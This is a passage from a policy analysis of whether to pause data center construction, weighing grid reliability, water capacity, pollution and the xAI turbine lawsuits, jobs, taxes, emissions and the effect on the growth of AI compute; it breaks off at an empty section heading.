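A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a wire came loose on another Northern Virginia transmission line. Data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to switch about a minute later, according to preliminary findings in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. The net drop in demand was about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of the PJM total. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour.

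The second wave is more worrying because the first group's reaction set it off. High voltage can damage equipment or cause further disturbances. PJM reported in August that the event had no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when proposing new rules, it called such events "serious threats". Both can be right, since the grid stayed up but the amount lost had more than doubled in two years.

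Data centers can also disturb the grid while they stay connected. During AI training, thousands of chips may pause together to exchange results or save their work. A site's power use can then fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and rise again just as fast, according to Mughees and colleagues. They also describe an oscillation of about 15 cycles a second that the utility Dominion traced to a single Virginia campus. On-site energy storage can smooth out these swings. Alberta's grid operator limits changes in demand to 10 MW a minute, so a 500 MW swing must take at least 50 minutes.

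The main remedy for sudden disconnections is a "ride-through" rule, which requires a data center to stay connected during brief changes in voltage or frequency. Texas already has one. The first data centers built to its standard were about to open in November 2026, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, a power equipment supplier that could profit from such rules, but PJM also wants them.

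NERC's first data center standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at high voltage (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards focus on connection requirements and better data, and its minimum ride-through requirements are not due until 2027.

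PJM's proposal would take effect sooner. From January 16, 2027, a new data center of 50 MW or more would have to meet ride-through requirements before connecting, and existing ones would have a year to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centers had followed them.

A pause would not stop the 10 GW of large sites already connected to PJM from disconnecting as they do now. It would help most by keeping new sites off the grid until PJM's rules take effect. But most data centers permitted in 2027 will take long enough to build that they would open under those rules even if FERC took an extra year to approve the rules. For sites that are nearly finished, FERC could make ride-through a condition of connecting, which would hold back only those that fail to meet it.

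## Would a pause protect water supplies?

A pause could protect a town whose water system has little to spare on hot days, because one large data center can need more water than the system has left. It would barely change the country's total water use, because data centers account for a very small share of it. Narrower measures can also address most of the local danger. A utility can refuse to connect a site until it has enough water to supply it, and a government can require cooling that uses less water.

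### How cooling uses water

A large data center moves heat outdoors in stages. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes a typical system:

1. Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips.
2. A heat exchanger passes that heat to a loop of water, which a refrigeration machine called a chiller keeps cold.
3. Another loop carries the heat outside and releases it, usually into the air.

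Most of the water loss happens outdoors. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain and replace part of the remaining water. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes instead, without evaporating any water. Some sites use dry coolers for most of the year and add a water spray on the hottest days.

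Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but the term can mislead. It usually means that the same liquid keeps circulating past the chips. The heat still has to leave the building, and it may do so through a cooling tower, which evaporates water. Filling the loops takes little water. The chilled-water loop at a 100 MW site needs at most about 1.5 million liters, roughly what eight American homes use indoors in a year.

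A site withdraws water from a river, a well or a public supply, and consumes the part it does not return, most of which evaporates. Data centers consume 70 to 90 percent of the water they withdraw, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). Homes consume only 5 to 15 percent, because most of their water goes down the drain to a treatment plant. Pipes and treatment plants have to handle the whole withdrawal, while consumption reduces what is left for people downstream.

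Many power plants also evaporate water to cool their steam. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts the direct consumption of US data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023. Estimates of power plants' water consumption are much less certain, partly because analysts count evaporation from hydropower reservoirs in different ways. If they attribute all of it to electricity, US hydropower consumes 84 liters per kWh. If they subtract what would have evaporated without the dam and divide the rest among all the reservoir's uses, it consumes about 4. Masanet found that such differences in method can change an estimate of US data centers' water use 24-fold.

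### One site on an average day and on the hottest day

Engineers rate a data center's water efficiency by the liters it consumes for each kWh its computers use. For a site with cooling towers, Han and colleagues assume 1.2 liters on average and 3 liters on the hottest day. A site whose computers draw a constant 100 MW uses 2.4 million kWh a day (100,000 kW × 24 hours), so on an average day:

- It consumes 2.4 million × 1.2, or 2.88 million liters.
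- If that is 75 percent of what it takes, it withdraws 3.84 million liters, or about 1 million gallons.
- An American household uses about 1,136 liters (300 gallons) a day, so the site withdraws as much as 3,400 households.

On the hottest day, it consumes 7.2 million liters and withdraws 9.6 million, as much as 8,500 households take on an average day. The table also includes a site that uses dry coolers and sprays water only in hot weather, and its figures are based on the same researchers' typical ones.

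| Cooling at a 100 MW site | Withdrawal on an average day | Withdrawal on the hottest day |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.0 million gallons (3,400 households) | 2.5 million gallons (8,500 households) |
| Dry coolers with a spray | 0.13 million gallons (420 households) | 0.8 million gallons (2,700 households) |
| Dry coolers only | Almost none | Almost none |

The household comparison changes a lot if it counts consumption instead of withdrawal. If a home consumes 10 percent of its water, or about 114 liters a day, the site with cooling towers consumes as much water as 25,000 homes on an average day. The withdrawal figure is the right one for a town worried about its pipes, and the consumption figure is the right one for people who depend on the same river.

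### Why a small annual total can hide a large peak

A water utility has to build enough capacity for its busiest day. The ratio of water use on that day to use on an average day, called the peaking factor, is typically 1.5 to 2.5 for a utility's customers as a group. Han and colleagues found that it is roughly 3 to 10 for data centers. It is highest at sites that need water only in hot weather. One Wisconsin data center was expected to average 23,000 gallons a day, as much as 77 households use, but asked for up to 700,000 gallons on a single day. The utility has to keep enough capacity ready for that peak, even though the data center's annual use would be small.

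The researchers estimated how much new capacity American data centers will need between 2024 and 2030:

1. They started with forecasts of the electricity that computers in large data centers will use.
2. They multiplied it by the water consumed per kWh, using 2024 reports from 12 companies. The average was 0.55 liters for the largest technology companies and 0.65 for companies that rent out data center space.
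3. They converted consumption to withdrawal and divided by 365 to get an average day.
4. They multiplied the result by a peaking factor of 4.5.

In the slow-growth case, data centers would withdraw 223 million gallons of water on an average day in 2030 but need capacity for about 1,003 million gallons a day, up from 306 million in 2024. That would require 697 million gallons a day of new capacity, or 1,451 million if growth is fast. If water use per kWh falls by 10 percent a year, the new capacity needed would be 227 million to 604 million gallons a day. At $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, the new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion without efficiency gains and $2 billion to $24 billion with them.

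Han and colleagues compare the need with New York City's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. This makes data centers look larger than they are, because it compares their busiest day with the city's average day. The estimate also depends heavily on the peaking factor, the ratio of peak to average use. Across Northern Virginia's data centers, the estimated factor was only 3.5 to 3.7, but a town has to serve the peak of its own data center, which may be far sharper. The researchers also added a 25 percent reserve because developers usually ask for more than they expect to use. Without the reserve, the new capacity needed would fall by about a fifth.

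The researchers take no position on whether to build data centers, and a pause is not among their four main recommendations. They want companies to report each site's peak water use, help pay for local upgrades, and plan their water and power use together. They also propose that data centers become "Pipe Neutral" by adding as much capacity to a water system as they take from it. To measure this, they subtract the capacity a developer takes from the capacity it adds, then divide by the town's spare capacity. A developer that takes 1.2 million gallons a day from a town with 2 million to spare, and adds nothing, scores −0.6. A score below −1 means the town does not have enough capacity to serve the site.

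Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compare individual sites with the systems that serve them. They share an author and much of their data with *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Their index is the share of a utility's daily capacity that a data center would consume on its peak day:

average withdrawal ÷ utility capacity × fraction consumed × peaking factor

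Across ten American sites, the index ranges from 0.2 percent in Henderson, Nevada, to 134 percent in Lebanon, Indiana, where Meta is building a campus. The Lebanon campus would consume 23.3 million liters on a peak day, while the utility can deliver 17.4 million. The index probably understates the strain on pipes, which have to carry all the water the campus withdraws, not only the part it consumes. The full withdrawal would peak at 174 percent of capacity. Both Lebanon percentages are calculations for an unfinished campus, and the city is adding 25 million gallons (95 million liters) a day of supply. Meta's full allocation of 8 million gallons (30 million liters) a day will not be available until 2031.

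The "feedback loop" in the title begins when water is scarce and developers choose dry cooling, which needs more electricity. Power plants then use more water to generate that electricity. AI could also save water by helping utilities find leaks, which account for much of the 19.5 percent of treated drinking water that American systems lose. But Akinade and colleagues found no study showing that such savings had offset a nearby data center's demand.

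### Is the alarm exaggerated?

The national figures support the sceptics. The table compares water withdrawals, using US Geological Survey data for 2010 to 2020 and Han and colleagues' estimates for data centers.

| Use | Withdrawal (million gallons a day) |
|---|---|
| Crop irrigation | About 105,000 |
| Power plants that use steam | About 104,000 |
| All public water systems | 35,400 |
| Data centers, 2024 | 68–79 |
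| Data centers, 2030, without efficiency gains | 223–402 |

Farm irrigation takes more than 1,000 times as much water as data centers took in 2024. In 2030, data centers would still account for only 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals by public water systems, but 4 to 7 percent of those systems' consumption.

Some warnings about water use are also hard to reconcile with these estimates. For example, Food & Water Watch's comparison with the water use of 18.5 million households implies about 5,500 million gallons a day, assuming each household uses 300 gallons a day. That is 14 times the highest 2030 withdrawal in the table.

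Sceptics often compare data centers with hamburgers or golf courses, which use a lot of water without causing similar alarm. Han and colleagues object that these comparisons mix different kinds of water. Most of a hamburger's water is rain that fell on crops, and golf courses get only 7 to 9 percent of theirs from municipal drinking water, while public systems supply nearly all the water that large data centers use for cooling. This objection doesn't undermine the sceptics' point about the national total, but it is a good answer about the capacity of pipes and treatment plants, since the national comparison doesn't help a town whose treatment plant is already full.

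### Where supply was strained, and where it was not

In West Des Moines, Iowa, the water utility's monthly reports show a large data center using 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average one. The data center was the utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025, though it used relatively little water in cool weather. The utility announced in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage".

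Google's planned data center in Botetourt County, Virginia, would initially need 2 million gallons of water a day and could eventually need 8 million. According to a county record, that expansion "will limit the water supply available" to the rest of the area and impair its development. The county would need a new source of water, which can take 20 years to find and bring into service. Google is expected to pay for about $300 million of water infrastructure, but this funding can't shorten the search by much.

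In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day, more than the system had to spare. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. Akinade and colleagues list the project as blocked, so the system's limited capacity stopped it without a pause.

Data centers have so far not strained the capacity of the Washington area's water system, despite alarm about the Potomac River. The environmental group American Rivers named the Potomac the country's most endangered river in 2026, citing data centers as a main threat to the area's drinking water. The region has the world's largest concentration of data centers, but they consume only about 15 million gallons on a peak day, about 1.9 percent of the more than 800 million gallons that its three main utilities can deliver.

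Data centers could still strain the river. They account for up to 12 percent of the region's water consumption in summer, when the river is lowest. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin, a government body, projects that their peak-day consumption could exceed 80 million gallons by 2050. Current use is low partly because many sites rely on dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that if all the data centers served by Loudoun Water, a local utility, had used evaporative cooling in 2024, they would have needed 20 to 50 million gallons a day at peak. The utility had less than 30 million gallons a day to spare in 2022.

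### Saving water by using more electricity

Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which a dry cooler cannot do. On a hot day, a dry-cooled site therefore has to run its fans harder or turn on its chillers when other customers' air conditioning is straining the grid. Companies report that evaporative cooling uses 10 to 35 percent less electricity than dry cooling at summer peaks.

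Dry cooling can still save water overall. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) modeled a Michigan data center whose computers draw 200 MW and calculated which power plants would run more to supply it.

| Cooling system | Electricity (TWh a year) | Water consumed on site (million m³) | Water consumed by power plants (million m³) | Total water (million m³) |
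|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Air-cooled | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |
| Mixed, depending on the weather | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |

Air cooling cut total water consumption by 44 percent but needed 32 percent more electricity. The researchers assumed that both single-method systems performed at the worst end of the usual range for midsize data centers, so a new, larger site should use less water and power than the study modeled. How much water air cooling saves also depends on how the local power plants are cooled.

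Newer AI equipment may ease the trade-off because it can run hotter. Masanet estimates that if the liquid entering the racks can be as warm as 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C. The trade-off will still remain in some places. Liquid-cooled AI racks still need air cooling for about 20 percent or more of their heat, and Meta reserved its 8 million gallons a day in Lebanon for a campus with closed-loop liquid cooling.

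### When a pause would help

The case for a pause is strongest when a town is about to promise water it may not have. A contract for several million gallons a day can use up a water system's spare capacity for decades, so the town has good reason to find out how much a site will need at its peak before signing. The Water Foundation supports moratoriums to give communities time to study the effects and set protections. It reports that two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress.

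But a one-year pause is too short to fix a shortage of capacity, since Lebanon's new supply will take about six years. A rule that ties each new connection to available capacity lasts as long as the shortage and lets other towns keep building. In the California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water*, the state's regulated utilities commit to serving a data center only when they can show that they have enough supply, treatment and pipes, and they want developers to pay for any upgrades. When a system cannot meet its peak demand, California regulators require it to seek a moratorium on new connections. That is also a pause, but it applies to all new customers and ends once the system can meet its peak demand.

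A disclosure rule can deal with secrecy without a pause, but only if it covers the right figures. The European Union requires data centers to report their water efficiency, and Akinade and colleagues write that California and Texas also require reports on water use. But annual averages would not have revealed the Wisconsin site's peak. A useful rule would cover withdrawal and consumption at each site, on an average day and on the peak day. It could also cover the water power plants use, which companies rarely disclose, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

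A pause on permits is also a slow response to drought, because it mostly affects sites that would have opened two or three years later. A contract that requires a data center to cut its water use during a drought would help right away. Cooling rules can prevent much of the problem. Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. In Uruguay, Google switched a planned data center to air cooling after a severe drought and public opposition. Google's original design would have needed about 2 million gallons of drinking water a day.

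Reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, is another option where a treatment plant is close enough. Amazon's cloud business uses it at 24 data center locations. Using it reduces demand on the drinking water supply, but evaporative cooling consumes as much reclaimed water as it would drinking water. If a town would otherwise return the treated wastewater to a river, people downstream lose that water.

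A pause can limit water use at distant power plants, which rules about a site's own cooling can't do. When Alston and colleagues modeled 4,625 MW of proposed data centers in Michigan, power plants accounted for 43 percent of the water consumed, some of it in river basins with no data center nearby. Regulators could reduce that share without a pause by requiring new data centers to bring additional wind or solar power, which consumes almost no water. In the model, spreading the same three data centers across the state instead of clustering them in the southeast also cut the largest increase in any basin's water depletion from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points.

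## What do host communities gain and lose?

A host community usually gains tax revenue, temporary construction work and a modest number of permanent jobs. The people who live nearest the site bear most of the noise and any exhaust from its generators. A pause gives officials time to write rules before the next project, but it does not affect generators that are already running. Noise limits, air permits and disclosure rules can prevent much of the local harm without a pause, if officials enforce them.

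### What the exhaust costs

Data centers normally run their diesel generators only for tests and emergencies, but a large site may have dozens. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, which raise the risk of heart and lung disease, and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Gas turbines pollute less per unit of electricity, but they may run all year if they are a site's main power supply.

Using diesel generators to relieve the grid during a heat wave adds exhaust on days when smog is already likely to be bad. Using batteries instead would avoid that exhaust.

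The best-known estimate of the health costs is *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They estimated the pollution from data centers' backup generators and from the power plants that supply them.
2. They used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate how far the pollution would spread.
3. They applied findings from earlier medical research to predict the additional illnesses and early deaths.
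4. They put a dollar value on each. Early deaths make up most of the total.

The estimated cost could reach $20 billion or more a year by 2030, including about 1,300 early deaths. For Virginia's backup generators alone, the estimate was $220 million to $300 million a year if they emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, and about half that if they emit 5 percent.

These figures are model estimates of how much illness to expect if the assumptions about emissions, weather and medicine are right, not counts of sick people. They don't show that asthma increased around any particular data center. Muller (2026) used a similar model and estimated that data centers' electricity use caused about $25 billion in damage in 2025, but that total includes climate damage as well as local pollution.

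Much of the modeled harm comes from power plants, which may be far from the data center. A town that blocks a data center may therefore protect the air in another county more than its own. If the data center runs turbines on site, though, its neighbors breathe the exhaust.

### xAI in Memphis and Mississippi

The AI company xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, on land already zoned for industry. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organization, the company used gas turbines without air permits. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, fought back in 2025.

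That June, the city paid for air tests around the site and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups, objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone forms as nitrogen oxides drift downwind in sunlight, so a few days of sampling beside the turbines would have been a poor way to detect it anyway. In July, the county health department permitted 15 turbines.

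For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP alleged that by April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). It said they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

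Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, 2026, three weeks after a contentious public hearing, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. On April 9, SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and two other groups. SELC (2026) argued that the regulator should have required offsets, which are emission cuts by other nearby polluters, because the Memphis area already fails the federal smog standard.

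Five days later, the NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act for installing turbines without permits. The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official asked the court to dismiss the case. By June, xAI had 57 turbines in Southaven, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

The alleged emissions grew too. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts them at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Scaling the NAACP's original figure from 27 turbines to 57 gives only about 3,600 tons, so the higher figure is probably also based on larger or dirtier turbines. Both the NAACP's original figure and the higher one are allegations about what the plant could emit, not measurements.

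The court turned down the Justice Department on October 19 and xAI on October 30. In the second ruling, Judge Debra Brown found that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The case can go ahead, but the judge has not decided what xAI must pay or change.

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated the whole plant as one violation lasting a year, that would come to about $45 million. If it counted 27 turbines separately, the total would be about $1.2 billion. The smaller sum might not deter a company in a hurry, because a three-month delay at a site of only 100 MW would cost about $178 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment's model.

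Memphis council members proposed a pause after the surprise announcement of a fourth data center, according to Blackmore (2026), in *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom*. The proposal passed a first vote on August 18. An October meeting on the issue ended in protests, calls to police and a fistfight, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*. On October 20, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council voted 7–5 to halt approvals for 135 days, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. If counted from the vote, the halt would end in early March 2027.

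This pause can't clean up the existing turbines, because Southaven is outside the city's authority and the data centers already running in Memphis can continue. "The only thing that we can do is land use," said Councilwoman Rhonda Logan, who blamed the industrial zoning for letting Musk build there. The most useful thing the council can do by March is probably to change that zoning so that a large data center needs specific approval.

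A statewide pause in 2025 could have prevented the Southaven pollution, since the turbines exist to power a data center. So could a regulator that insisted on permits before the first turbine ran. Judge Brown found no exemption in the law for turbines on trailers, but she ruled more than a year after xAI began installing them. When officials don't enforce a permit rule, a pause has the advantage of being easier to check.

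### Noise, farmland and secrecy

Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise. They say the noise is nearly constant, makes them lose sleep and lowers the value of their homes, according to Route Fifty. xAI and SpaceX call the residents' legal theories "flawed", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

Doubling the number of identical machines adds about 3 decibels of noise. Going from 18 turbines to 57 at the same distance would add about 5 decibels (10 × log₁₀(57/18)), and people generally hear an increase of 10 decibels as twice as loud. A limit on the total sound reaching the nearest homes would account for that growth, while separate limits for each machine would not. It would also apply to existing sites, which a pause usually does not affect. Some noise limits give little weight to low-pitched hums, so a town may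 need a separate standard for those.

Farmland losses are small nationally but can be large locally. Some sites cover more than 1,000 acres, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*. If each of the roughly 1,500 planned data centers that local groups were fighting in June took 1,000 acres of farmland, together they would use about 0.2 percent of the country's 880 million acres of farmland. But a single site of that size covers more than one and a half square miles, and few owners would turn it back into fields. A pause protects that land from data centers for a year, while agricultural zoning can protect it for longer and from warehouses and housing too.

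Secrecy makes all of these losses harder to prevent, because residents who learn of a project just before the vote can't ask for a noise limit or a different site. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) found that transparency was among the most common concerns in more than 1,200 public actions over data centers since early 2024. It also found more opposition in places that already have data centers. That could mean experience turns people against them, although wider anxiety about AI may also contribute.

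A disclosure rule could ban nondisclosure agreements between officials and developers and require public notice before a town sells land or changes its zoning. It would need few technical studies, so a council could pass it quickly. A pause helps with projects already under secret discussion, because it stops officials from approving them before residents find out.

### How many jobs?

Developers' job estimates usually come from models that count jobs at the site, jobs at suppliers, and jobs created when those workers spend their wages. If a site has 150 employees and the model uses a multiplier of 3, the developer can promise 450 jobs. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* explains that the totals depend on how much of the spending stays in the area. They are also gross figures, so they don't subtract jobs that would have existed without the project.

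Comparing places with and without data centers should give a better answer, but developers prefer places with good power supplies, fiber-optic cables and often a growing economy. Those places might have gained jobs anyway. Three teams of economists tried to account for this in 2026.

Yue and Zeng tracked counties before and after their first data center opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years and by 3.5 percent in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5 percent. Almost all the gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose 4.1 percent. In rural counties, the effects on jobs and wages were negligible, although unemployment fell slightly. Georgia Tech notes that rural sites often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialists from outside.

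In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5 percent rise is 3,500 jobs, many times the number a data center employs. Suppliers and local spending could account for some of the difference. Jobs may also have already been growing faster in the counties with data centers than in the ones without.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to remove that bias by using facts that predate most data centers to predict where they would grow. They combined each county's distance from long-distance fiber cables and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980 with the growth of data centers abroad, which no single American county could have caused. Across changes from 1995 to 2020, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue was associated with 3.9 percent more employment.

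That result weakened when the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state. The estimate fell to 2.6 percent, and they could no longer rule out zero. The effect on construction jobs almost disappeared, but the increases in house prices and the number of businesses remained. The education measure is also questionable, because cities with many college graduates in 1980 have prospered for reasons unrelated to data centers. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced it with measures based on fiber routes and access points and still found gains in employment and wages. They also found higher house prices and larger withdrawals from public water supplies.

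Ma sums up the research as showing that private employment rises 3.5 to 5 percent after a county gets its first large data center. The upper end matches an early draft of Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026), which found an increase of 4 to 5 percent. They have since revised the draft sharply. The new version, described in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, covers about 1,500 facilities, up from 770, and compares them with 52 projects that developers announced and then canceled.

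The revised estimate is only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Employment in data processing grew by 56 percent over ten years, but from a small base. Wages did not change. Home prices rose 2 to 5 percent, which helps owners and hurts renters.

The revised study deserves more weight than the others because a canceled project shows that a developer once considered the place suitable. But fifty-two is a small number, and some developers may have canceled because the local economy was weakening, which would make the completed data centers look better by comparison. All three studies also rely mostly on data centers built before today's very large AI campuses.

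Even 150 jobs can matter to a small town. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. The town benefits less if most of the workers commute from Kansas City.

### Taxes and tax breaks

Tax revenue is often the larger gain. A data center adds a lot of expensive property to the tax base and few children to the local schools. Ma cites research showing that property taxes from data centers sometimes cover a large share of a local budget and allow lower tax rates. But servers lose their value quickly, so the revenue falls unless the owner keeps replacing them. The federal moratorium bill's ban on upgrades could therefore reduce the revenue towns get from existing data centers.

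Memphis spends 25 percent of the tax revenue from Colossus on neighborhoods within five miles. That share came to $3.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year, which implies total revenue of about $13 million. The largest part of a proposed plan, $1.4 million, would go to home repairs and other housing help.

Tax breaks reduce these gains, and often a different government loses the revenue. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings, or about $180 per resident. A county can profit from a data center's property taxes while the state as a whole loses money.

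How much the state loses depends on how many of the data centers would have come without the exemption, and state auditors' estimates differ widely. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment would not have come without the exemption. Georgia's auditors estimated that about 70 percent of the investment in their state would have come anyway. If Virginia's estimate is right, the state loses about $160 million of the $1.6 billion it exempts, which is the tax on the 10 percent that would have come anyway. If Georgia's figure applied in Virginia, the loss would be about $1.1 billion.

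Brookings figures lend some support to Georgia's answer for the largest companies. In counties with hyperscale sites, incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment, too little to outweigh power, land and fiber when a company chooses a site. They equal 62 percent in counties where landlords rent out data center space, and those sites bring the fewest jobs. On a $1 billion hyperscale campus with 150 workers, even 2 percent comes to about $133,000 per job.

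A legislature can end a tax break without pausing construction, as Maine did after its governor vetoed a moratorium. If the critics of tax breaks are right, the state would lose few projects and collect more from the rest.

### Greenhouse gases

A data center that draws a constant 1,000 megawatts uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. Efficient gas plants emit about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so they would emit about 3.5 million tons a year to supply it. Coal plants would emit more than twice as much.

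A one-year pause in the PJM region might hold back about 7.5 GW of demand. If gas would have supplied all of it, the pause would prevent about 26 million tons of emissions that year, roughly half a percent of US energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so total emissions matter more than when they occur. A data center that opens a year late and then runs for the same 20 years emits just as much, unless its electricity has become cleaner. If emissions per megawatt-hour fall by 3 percent a year, the one-year delay cuts its lifetime emissions by 3 percent.

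A pause could do more by changing what utilities build. A 1,000 MW gas plant that runs 60 percent of the time emits about 63 million tons of carbon dioxide over 30 years. If the pause ends with a rule that new data centers must bring new clean power, it might prevent much of those emissions. Without such a rule, the utility may build the gas plant a year later.

Emissions from coal plants could fall sooner. If a pause led owners to close 3 GW of old coal plants that would otherwise have run half the time, they would fall by about 13 million tons a year. Other plants would replace some of the power, and their emissions would offset part of the reduction. The closures would also make power shortages more likely. All of these reductions would be smaller if the blocked projects were built elsewhere, and a move to a region that relies on coal could increase total emissions.

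### What a pause adds, and the price of waiting

Narrower rules cover most of the local harms, and a pause adds different things to each.

| Harm | Narrower rule | What a pause adds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A limit on total sound at the nearest homes | Time to set the limit before approving more sites |
| Exhaust | An air permit before any engine or turbine runs | Protection where the regulator won't enforce permits |
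| Secret deals | Public notice and a ban on nondisclosure agreements | A stop to projects already under discussion |
| Loss of farmland | Agricultural zoning | Time to change the zoning |
| Few local benefits | A community benefit agreement | A stronger bargaining position |

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as local hiring, money for housing or limits on generator use. The Carnegie figures suggest that a developer could afford to pay far more than Memphis's $3.3 million a year to avoid a year's delay. But the town must be willing to lift the pause in return. A contract negotiated in secret may also serve officials better than it serves nearby residents.

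A pause would also cost the host town money. Suppose a town expects $13 million a year in taxes from a data center for 20 years. At a discount rate of 6 percent, that revenue is worth about $149 million today. A year's delay lowers its value by about $8 million. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the developer leaves for good, the town loses another $14 million on average. A pause would then be worthwhile for the town only if better rules were worth more than about $22 million to its residents. The town would also go without a year of construction wages, though most of them would come later if the project survives.

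Lawsuits can add to a community's costs. The developer DC BLOX sued Nashville over a temporary moratorium that stopped its project near the city's zoo. A federal judge dismissed the case, but the company planned to file an amended complaint, according to West Kentucky Star.

The balance differs from town to town. In Jay, Maine, the developer planned to spend $550 million converting a closed paper mill. The site was already industrial, so the project would not have taken farmland, and a town that has lost its mill may not get another offer. The studies suggest a rural town like Jay should expect to gain more from the taxes than from the jobs. Southwest Memphis has less to lose from a pause than Jay, because it already has data centers and can't add more exhaust and still meet the smog standard.

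## Would a construction pause slow AI progress?

A one-year pause would probably delay AI progress by months at most. A complete and lasting halt in the growth of computing power could delay it by years, but a ban on new buildings would not stop that growth. Companies could still finish sites already under construction, put new chips in existing buildings and find better methods. A pause on permits would also take more than a year to affect the supply of computing power, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research before then.

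### How compute makes AI more capable

Compute improves AI directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better training methods. Researchers usually test a new method on small models and then on larger ones, and each method that works gets more capability out of every later training run. Experiments can take most of the compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes, in one version of its model, that training accounts for only about a tenth of what a company spends on research and development.

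Forecasters often multiply the gains from the two routes and call the product "effective compute". If a company trains a model with four times as much compute, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result, the gain is the same as from using 12 times as much compute with the old methods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several forecasts that work this way.

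### Existing compute and new compute

A construction pause limits how much compute companies can add, but they keep what they already have. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The table compares growth at that rate with two kinds of halt, starting from 100 units of compute.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
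|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 100 | 220 | 484 | 1,065 |
| One-year halt, then the old growth rate | 100 | 100 | 220 | 484 |
| Permanent halt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even in the last row, the company can run its 100 units day and night, so it can keep training models and testing ideas. After a one-year halt, it is a year behind where it would have been. It could narrow the gap by building faster once the halt ended, and a stock of unused chips would help.

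A pause on permits would take time to produce the outcome in the second row, because sites already approved would keep adding compute. As with electricity demand, the shortfall in compute from a pause in 2027 would mostly appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

### What slower compute growth would cost

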